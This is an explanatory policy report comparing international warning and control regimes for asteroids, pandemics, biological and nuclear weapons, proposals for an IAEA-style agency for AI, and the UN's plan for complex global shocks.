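| Late December 2024 | 0.05% | First estimates |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% | Astronomers expect it to pass 1% |
| January 29 | 1.3% | IAWN issues a formal warning |
| February 18 | 3.1% | The estimate peaks |
| February 19 | 1.5% | New observations bring it down |
| February 20 | 0.28% | It falls below the warning threshold |
| February 24 | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

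The asteroid was never on course to hit the Earth, and the estimated chance of a collision rose only because astronomers were learning more. Suppose they know that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 1,000,000 km long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so if it lies on that line, the chance of a collision is 1.3 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. When the line shrinks again and no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes the same process in terms of possible orbits. At first, a growing percentage of them ended in a collision.

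In mid-January, one of NASA's orbit specialists calculated a 70 percent chance that the estimated chance of impact would pass 1 percent, so officials had about two weeks to prepare for a warning that would probably be false. If the estimates are sound, about 99 out of 100 objects at the 1 percent threshold will miss. An institution can tolerate that many false alarms when a warning requires little more than emails and telescope time, but it could not launch a spacecraft every time.

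By January 28, all three centers agreed that the chance of impact had passed 1 percent. The asteroid rose to level 3 on the Torino scale, the highest rating for any object since the much larger Apophis in 2004. IAWN's warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 meters and said blast damage could reach 50 km from the impact. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. An impact could have destroyed a city but would not have threatened civilization.

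The UN's space office passed the warning on to all member states the next day. An official there describes it as the first such notice under the 2015 UN resolution on the system (Kofler, in *Protecting Earth from the asteroid impact hazard*).

The chance of impact was above 1 percent, the possible impact was less than eight years away and the asteroid was probably larger than 50 meters, so the conditions for mission planning appeared to be met. But SMPAG decided on February 5 that it was too early to recommend a mission. It would keep watching the asteroid and reconsider around the end of April, when the asteroid would be fading from view. Borzych notes that the thresholds are only guidance, so SMPAG may act when they are met but does not have to.

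Waiting was sensible, since it would have taken about three months and the next observations would probably settle the question. But IAWN had warned that the chance of impact might climb to a few tens of percent before the asteroid disappeared from view until June 2028. Governments would then have had to start paying for a mission without knowing whether they needed one, or wait until only four and a half years remained before the possible impact. A NASA engineer found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in February 2027, but concluded that nobody could currently get one ready that quickly.

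Later observations confirmed the all-clear. In March 2025, the James Webb Space Telescope narrowed the asteroid's size to between 53 and 67 meters. For a while the asteroid could still have hit the Moon, with a chance that NASA put as high as 4.3 percent, but new observations by the telescope in February 2026 ruled that out too. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 km in 2032 and will not hit the Earth in the next 100 years.

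### Moving an asteroid

In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 meters wide that circles a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. Dimorphos had taken about 12 hours to complete each orbit, and the crash shortened that by 33 minutes. NASA reports that debris thrown off by the impact roughly doubled the push from the spacecraft alone.

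The crash also changed the time the pair takes to orbit the Sun, but only by 0.15 seconds in 770 days. At their average speed of roughly 23 km per second, that shifts them by about 3.5 km per orbit, or less than 170 km in a century. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so a shift that small would hardly ever turn a hit into a miss. A small asteroid on its own would move much more than this heavy pair did, but the result shows why planners want decades of warning.

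ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the two asteroids in November 2026 to study the damage, and ESA planned to release the spacecraft's first close-up pictures of Dimorphos on November 25 (Tingley (2026), in *Europe unveils 1st close-up views of asteroid Dimorphos after NASA's DART impact*). Knowing more about the crater and Dimorphos's structure should help engineers predict how the same method would affect another asteroid.

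### How an outbreak becomes an international emergency

For epidemics, the rules are in the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding on nearly every state. The World Health Organization's members rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. An alarm goes through five steps:

1. **Assessment.** National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. They ask four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?
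2. **Notification.** If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For smallpox, SARS, wild polio and new types of human influenza, a single case is enough.
3. **Verification.** The WHO can also follow up reports from elsewhere, such as the news. When it asks a government about one, the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.
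4. **Advice.** The WHO's director-general calls an emergency committee of outside experts, and the affected country can present its views. The committee advises on whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.
5. **Declaration.** The director-general makes the final decision and issues recommendations, which expire after three months unless renewed.

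The WHO's director-general can declare an emergency without the agreement of the committee that advises him. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did so over mpox in July 2022, after his committee failed to reach a consensus. But the director-general has no power to enforce his recommendations.

Unlike the asteroid thresholds, the four questions contain no numbers. The country with the most to lose from an alarm is the first to judge what counts as "serious" or "significant". But the regulations apply whatever the cause of an outbreak, so uncertainty about the cause need not delay a report.

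### January 2020

On December 31, 2019, health officials in Wuhan announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause, seven of them severe. The first two questions were therefore easy to answer, because the illness was both serious and unusual. Those two answers were enough to require notification, even though nobody yet knew how far the illness might spread.

The WHO learned of the outbreak from that public announcement and from a disease-reporting website. It asked China for information on January 1 and received it on January 3, later than the rules allow. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the disease. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until January 20.

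The emergency committee was almost evenly split when it met on January 22, and it was still divided when it met again the next day. By then there were 584 reported cases, nearly all in China, and some members thought it was too early to declare an emergency. Tedros did not declare one. The committee complained that it could only choose between an emergency and no emergency, and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

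The committee met for the third time on January 30. By then there were about 7,800 cases, more than 13 times as many as a week earlier, and the disease had reached 18 other countries. This time the committee supported declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so the same day. An independent panel set up at the request of the WHO's members concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably qualified as an emergency by January 22.

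The lost week mattered, but the main failure was that many governments did little in February in response to the declaration, the highest alert the regulations provided. Some paid more attention in March, when Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic, although that word had no legal force under the regulations. Many countries also imposed travel bans against the committee's advice. An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had been readier to act on it.

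### The reforms since COVID-19

In June 2024, the WHO's members added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for infectious diseases that already qualify as international emergencies and meet four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, and it must need a faster, fairer and better coordinated international response. A high risk is enough for each of the first three conditions, so the director-general can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals fill up. The change took effect in September 2025.

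In 2020 the committee had asked for an alert level below the existing one, but governments added one above it. The new level might get more attention than the old one, though experts who are unsure in the first weeks of an outbreak still have no milder warning to issue. It also does not allow the WHO to order a lockdown or close a border.

The WHO's members also adopted a Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. The WHO calls it legally binding, but no country is bound by it yet. It cannot open for signature until members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens, and it then needs 60 ratifications to come into force.

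The annex is meant to settle an old dispute over access to disease samples and vaccines. Vaccine developers need samples and genetic data from wherever a disease appears, but poorer countries fear that they will hand these over and then be unable to afford the vaccine. For this reason, Indonesia stopped sharing most of its H5N1 bird flu samples in 2007. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Once the annex is in place, the new alert level could therefore trigger concrete action, which it does not do now.

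Members had planned to adopt the annex in May 2026 but failed to agree on it in time. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an advocacy group's account of the September talks, describes disagreement even over the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and questions about which laboratories and databases should take part. After another round in November, members said they aimed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

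The United States will not join the final bargain. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, citing the organization's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American payments, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. His administration also rejected the 2024 amendments, calling them a threat to national sovereignty. The WHO lost its largest funder, and members cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The annex will also be less useful without the United States, because many of the companies most likely to develop a vaccine are American.

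### The gap for engineered pathogens

The health regulations and the UN's general plan for global emergencies both take effect once people are falling ill. That could be too late for an engineered virus with a long incubation period, and stopping it earlier would require finding the laboratory that made it.

No international body is responsible for detecting engineered pathogens before they are released. The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its permanent support unit started in 2006 with three staff. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto or an ally with one. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council rejected its call for an investigation. The UN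 Secretary-General can send experts to investigate the alleged use of a biological weapon, but by then an engineered pathogen would already have been released.

The Soviet Union showed early on the danger of relying on promises. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

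From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to negotiate a system of inspections. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have visited some of them, and a member could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefense laboratories. The talks collapsed, and nothing has replaced them.

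The first objection had some merit. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small laboratory can remove the evidence before a visitor arrives. But imperfect inspections can still be useful. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and letting foreigners visit them would have made the program much harder to hide. Inspections would help less against a few people in an ordinary laboratory.

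### Why the asteroid alarm works more smoothly

Astronomers do not need a government's permission to look at an asteroid. They published observations of 2024 YR4 from at least 63 telescopes and other facilities around the world, and an amateur in Japan owned one of the first to confirm the asteroid. Anyone who doubted NASA's estimate could compare it with ESA's. The evidence about the outbreak in Wuhan was in hospitals and laboratories that the Chinese government controlled, and outsiders had few ways to check the government's account.

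Nobody makes money from an asteroid or wants to keep one as a weapon, so nobody had a reason to hide 2024 YR4. Reporting an outbreak, by contrast, can be expensive. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five neighboring countries within two days. The warning gave the rest of the world time to prepare, but South Africa lost visitors and trade, as other governments will have noticed. A country with a secret weapons program has even more to lose by disclosing it.

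The asteroid alarm is vulnerable too, because it depends heavily on the United States. NASA coordinates the network and paid for the telescope that discovered 2024 YR4. In January 2025, wildfires near Los Angeles forced most of NASA's orbit specialists to evacuate, and one colleague in Idaho kept up much of the essential work. If the United States lost interest in asteroids as it has in the WHO, Europe could take over part of the job, but probably not all of it at once.

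The most expensive part of the system, deflecting an asteroid that threatens Earth, is also untested. No treaty settles who would decide to launch such a mission or who would pay for it, and SMPAG's legal group is still working on questions of responsibility and liability. A push that was too weak might only move the impact elsewhere. For 2024 YR4, the possible impact sites included open ocean as well as land in South America, Africa and South Asia. If the chance of a collision had reached 50 percent, a country near the edge of the risk zone might reasonably have objected to a mission that could bring the asteroid down on its own people.

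## Nuclear weapons: the failed plan for international ownership and the inspections that followed

Governments have a much stronger reason to hide a bomb program than to hide an outbreak. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed to solve this problem by putting the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under an international body. The plan failed, and countries now control their own nuclear industries while inspectors check them. Some people want to copy this system for AI.

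### How the Baruch Plan would have worked

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. It built on a report largely inspired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. Goldschmidt, a scientist who had advised the French delegation, explains in his 1986 account *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the report rejected a simple ban with inspections because countries that ran their own nuclear plants could use them to make weapons.

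Baruch's speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, called for an International Atomic Development Authority with these powers:

- **Raw materials.** It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
- **Dangerous plants.** It would run every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities and own what they produced. It would also spread the plants and stockpiles around the world.
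- **Other nuclear work.** It would license and inspect activities such as running research reactors.
- **Research.** It alone could study nuclear explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognize misuse.

The monopoly would have made inspection much easier. Any enrichment plant not run by the Authority would have been illegal, so inspectors would only have had to find it. When countries may enrich uranium for power stations, inspectors also have to work out what each plant is for.

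But a government could seize an Authority plant on its territory. Baruch thought a country that did so might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for seizing a plant, possessing a bomb or obstructing the Authority. The permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto these penalties, though they would keep their veto on other matters.

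The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Under the original report, it would first hand over its know-how, then its plants and bomb material, and its weapons last.

### Control first or disarmament first?

Five days later, the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty's ratification. Only the United States had any at the time. Each government would then have to pass laws to punish its own violators, and there would be no international inspectors. According to *Atomic Energy*, a news report in Papers Past, Gromyko said in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could impose sanctions on violators.

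Neither starting with disarmament nor starting with inspections was safe for both sides. If the United States had disarmed first and the Soviet Union had then refused inspections, the Americans would have given up their main counterweight to the large Soviet army. If the Soviet Union had let inspectors in first and the United States had then kept its bombs, the Americans would have known which sites to bomb. Goldschmidt explains that the Soviets relied on keeping the locations of their military and industrial sites secret to protect them from atomic attack. Dividing the process into stages would have reduced the risk at each step, but one side would still have had to go first.

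Baruch pressed for a vote, although Time's *Atomic Age* reported that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility. On December 30, 1946, ten members of the commission voted in favor, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so it went no further. The commission gave up in May 1948.

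Dropping the ban on vetoes would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which presents documents from Stalin's archive, quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up the program.

The Soviet position softened in June 1947, when Gromyko proposed that countries keep their own nuclear industries but let an international commission regularly inspect mines and plants, check their accounts and investigate suspected violations. He still insisted that the ban on weapons take effect first, and the majority rejected his plan by 9 votes to 2 in April 1948. Goldschmidt, who helped to write the rejection, later wondered whether the West had missed a chance. He and his colleagues had called it "completely unrealistic" to expect countries to renounce the bomb without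 assurance that nobody else could make one. By 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had renounced them without that assurance.

He doubts that anyone could have finished a treaty before the first Soviet test in August 1949. But he thinks that if talks had been further along, they might have led to an early agreement, while there were only two nuclear powers, each with a small arsenal.

### Inspections in place of ownership

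The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not use its help to make weapons. These two jobs can conflict. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows only five countries to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament in good faith. A member can withdraw with three months' notice.

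The strictest obligations fall on countries without nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors check only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

### Significant quantities and detection deadlines

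Safeguards work like an audit. A plant's operator measures its nuclear material and reports the total, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything.

Inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating this amount as the minimum needed for a nuclear explosion.

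| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, and uranium is "highly enriched" when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. The deadlines roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The glossary passage in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* assumes that the country already has the secret workshops, has practiced the process and has finished the rest of the bomb. Spent fuel gets a longer deadline because the country must first extract the plutonium from it.

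The accounting becomes less reliable at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors have to make up for this with cameras, seals and frequent visits.

Iraq exposed a bigger weakness in the inspections. It belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had also been running a large secret weapons program, partly in other buildings at a site they already inspected. They had no right to enter those buildings, and accounting for the declared material could not reveal what was happening inside them.

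The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may reveal secret enrichment. But the protocol is voluntary, and the IAEA counted 136 countries with one in force around 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Inspectors in Iraq were also limited to declared sites.

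### What happens after a finding of non-compliance

The IAEA's 35-country board decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The agency's statute requires the board to report violations to the UN Security Council. The Council then decides whether to impose sanctions, which any of its five permanent members can veto.

**North Korea** joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and the board found it in non-compliance in April 1993. The Security Council only called on it to cooperate. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested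 a bomb in 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the program in response to that test, 13 years after the board's finding.

Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The IAEA now relies on satellite images and public information. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the exterior of another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant was finished by late October 2026. The agency could watch the construction but had no view of the interior. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

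**Iran** has stayed in the NPT. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later.

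The agreement also included a way around the veto problem. If a party complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Iran's allies Russia and China could not block the sanctions, but they refused to recognize them, and the procedure could not make them comply.

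By then, military action had overtaken the legal process. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. In November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

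The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At that level, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Most of the enrichment needed to reach weapons grade is also already done. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 988 of the others to reach 60 percent, and only about 4 more to reach 90 percent.

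Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not verified this stockpile for 17 months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites. The Soviet Union had a similar worry in 1946, since inspectors who find a site may also help someone bomb it. The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants but also left the IAEA knowing less about Iran's most dangerous material.

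### The event scale and the duty to warn

The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly rich countries, introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990 to rate the severity of nuclear accidents. It has seven levels, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor problem with safety equipment |
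| 2 | Incident | A worker receives more than the annual radiation limit |
| 3 | Serious incident | Fire at Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, 2011 |

Like the Torino scale for asteroids, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale helps officials explain an event to the public and does not oblige anyone to act. The country where the accident happens chooses the rating. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 and took a month to raise it to level 7. Level 7 is the highest rating and has no upper limit, so it includes both Fukushima and Chernobyl, even though Fukushima released about a tenth as much radioactive material by an early Japanese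 estimate.

The duty to warn comes from a separate treaty. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, but the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. By September, governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Members must immediately warn, directly or through the IAEA, countries that an accident might affect, and say where and when it happened and what it may release. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, although countries may report them voluntarily.

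The treaty requires a report when a release could cross a border and matter for another country's safety, and the government that had the accident is the first to judge whether it could. In the fall of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and the evidence pointed to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no country ever reported an accident. The levels were too low to harm people elsewhere in Europe, so the treaty may not have required a report. But neighbors can detect radiation even if a government doesn't report it, so a large release is hard to hide.

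### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders and the UN secretary-general were among those who suggested an agency for AI modeled on the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains one of the more detailed designs. The proposed agency would set safety standards, check that companies and countries followed them, and help to spread AI's benefits. Countries without certified regulation could not import advanced AI chips, which would give them a strong reason to join. The agency would start small, like the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

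The comparison depends heavily on whether the agency controls chips or model weights.

| Feature | Bomb material | AI chips | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can people copy it? | No | No | Yes, almost for free |
| How can inspectors find it? | Radiation and traces in dust | Sales records and power use | It may leave no physical trace |
| How much is dangerous? | A few kilograms | An amount that falls as training methods improve | One copy |
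| Does its form reveal its purpose? | Partly, through the level of enrichment | Hardly at all | Only through testing |
| How much warning is there? | Weeks to a year | Often months, during training | Possibly none after a theft |

In some ways, advanced chips are easier to control than uranium. Belfield notes that only one to three companies in the world can carry out many of the steps in making these chips, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore control the supply of chips. The largest training runs are also hard to hide because they need enormous data centers and a great deal of electricity. Later proposals for an AI treaty rely on these features.

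But nobody can define a lasting "significant quantity" of chips. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. If that compute halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in a little over three years, and a limit that once covered only a few giant companies would have to cover many more. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more compute, and he grants that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case.

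Nuclear-style audits are a worse fit for AI model weights. A thief would copy the weights and leave the original in place, so an audit would find nothing missing. Inspectors would have to check the security before a theft, because detecting it even within a day could be too late.

One of three common objections Belfield answers is that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. He replies that safety tests will produce the evidence. That should help, but the Baruch Plan failed even though both sides could see what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima. Another objection is that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield replies that training requires huge physical facilities, which is a good answer for new models but a poor one for stolen models, because they have already been trained.

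The third objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield reasonably replies that most assessments consider it a success. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The IAEA probably deserves part of the credit, along with American security guarantees and the bomb's cost. Still, a few failures may be tolerable with nuclear weapons because other countries can deter the new owner. An agency with the IAEA's record would not be good enough if one uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity.

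*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many scholars reject a direct copy of the IAEA, citing its weak enforcement, the speed of AI development and the leading role of private companies. Some prefer to combine parts of several institutions. Others are more hopeful about inspection. Baker, for example, argues that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

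Hatz thinks the nuclear analogy is useful even where the technologies differ. It gives people a vocabulary for describing races and deterrence, cautionary examples of plans that failed, and an easier way to discuss bold ideas such as an international monopoly over compute. In one of the works she reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals are unlikely to accept a plan that locks in one country's lead.

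An AI agency would also have to start by inspecting the countries that lead in the technology, where the IAEA has the least power. The IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, but the most capable AI models come from the United States and China. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China might accept a similar bargain to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else. Unless they also opened their own laboratories, however, the agency's inspections would miss the most capable models.

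## The United Nations' plan for global emergencies

The WHO has rules for outbreaks and the IAEA has rules for nuclear material, but no agency is responsible for a crisis that hits health, electricity and finance at once. In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a general procedure for such emergencies. In 2024, governments agreed to a much weaker version.

### Gaps in the existing system

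Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's Digital Library and found that most mentions of existential risks concerned nuclear war. They urge UN members to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, climate engineering and supervolcanoes, similar to existing action on nuclear war and asteroids.

How often an organization mentions a danger is a rough measure of what it does about it. The UN has discussed nuclear war for decades without disarming any country, while its work on asteroids functions fairly well but gets little attention. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a Cambridge survey first published in 2019, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) instead listed the treaties, international bodies and expert networks that governments had set up for each danger, and noted the gaps.

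| Danger | What existed in 2019 | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war and climate change | Several treaties | Weak enforcement |
| Chemical weapons | A treaty and an agency with about 500 staff | Unclear rules on chemicals for police use |
| Biological weapons | A treaty and three support staff | No inspections |
| Asteroids | A warning network and a mission planning group | Little preparation for an impact |
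| Cyberwarfare | A non-binding manual that only NATO members endorsed, and an agreement among six states | No worldwide rules |
| Advanced AI | Companies' own policies and expert groups | No international law |
| Climate engineering | Little or nothing | Almost everything |

Some of this is out of date. The European Union now regulates the most capable AI models, and the UN has set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. But Rhodes and Kemp also found that no central body had the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response to them, and that is still true.

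The Global Priorities Project had already suggested remedies in 2017. Workshops in Oxford and Helsinki produced more than 100 proposals, and over 50 researchers and policymakers helped choose three: rules for research on climate engineering, international exercises for a severe engineered pandemic, and a campaign to get governments to take existential risk seriously. Ideas for the campaign ranged from joint declarations and training courses to a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction.

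Another idea is an intergovernmental panel on global catastrophic risks, which would review research on these dangers much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. It would also study how the dangers interact, and its reports could describe disagreements among experts without having to resolve them. In one design, each participating country has one vote, and work on a report can begin only if 90 percent of those voting approve the topic. If all 193 UN members voted, 20 could block a report on AI.

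A panel like this would only describe dangers and recommend policies. Guterres wanted a way to respond to them.

### The emergency platform

In his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" that would activate automatically in any sufficiently large crisis, whatever its cause. It would bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and outside experts, but would not be a permanent body.

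The United Nations' policy brief *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) details the plan. It defines a complex global shock as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant proportion of the world's population and causes further damage across several sectors. Its two examples from this century are COVID-19 and the 2022 surge in living costs. Its list of possible future shocks does not name AI, but includes pandemics, the accidental or deliberate release of a biological agent, large cyberattacks, major events in space and unforeseen events, or "black swans".

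Guterres asked the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform. Before convening it, the Secretary-General would consult the Assembly's president, the relevant governments or regional organizations, the agencies concerned and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. The platform would run for a limited period, which the Secretary-General could extend. Participants would promise money, expertise or policy changes, and would be accountable for keeping those promises.

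The trigger in the brief is the judgment of one person, the Secretary-General, who would consider how severe, far-reaching and complex the crisis was and whether an existing body could handle it. The brief sets no numerical threshold for any of these. It keeps the word "automatically", which seems to mean only that he would not need a new vote of the Assembly each time. Astronomers, by contrast, issue a warning when the chance of an impact passes 1 percent, which leaves much less room for dispute.

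Guterres had already organized a similar response without the new authority. In April 2022, as food and fuel prices soared after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance and recruited six heads of state and government to champion it. The Assembly welcomed the group a month later. The platform's main advantage would have been speed, because the procedures would already exist and agencies would have agreed in advance to lend staff.

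### What governments agreed to

World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future on September 22, 2024. Action 54 of the final text, in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, deals with complex global shocks but does not mention an emergency platform.

| | 2023 proposal | 2024 Pact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | The Secretary-General has standing authority to convene a platform | He is to "consider approaches" to a stronger response "within existing authorities" |
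| Size of the shock | It affects a significant proportion of the world's population | It affects a significant proportion of both countries and people |
| War | Not on the list of possible shocks | Does not count by itself, though its wider effects might |
| Role of governments | He consults the relevant ones | "National ownership and consent" guide the response |
| Time limit | A limited period, which he can extend | None, since there is no platform |
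| Promises | Participants must answer for keeping them | No provision |

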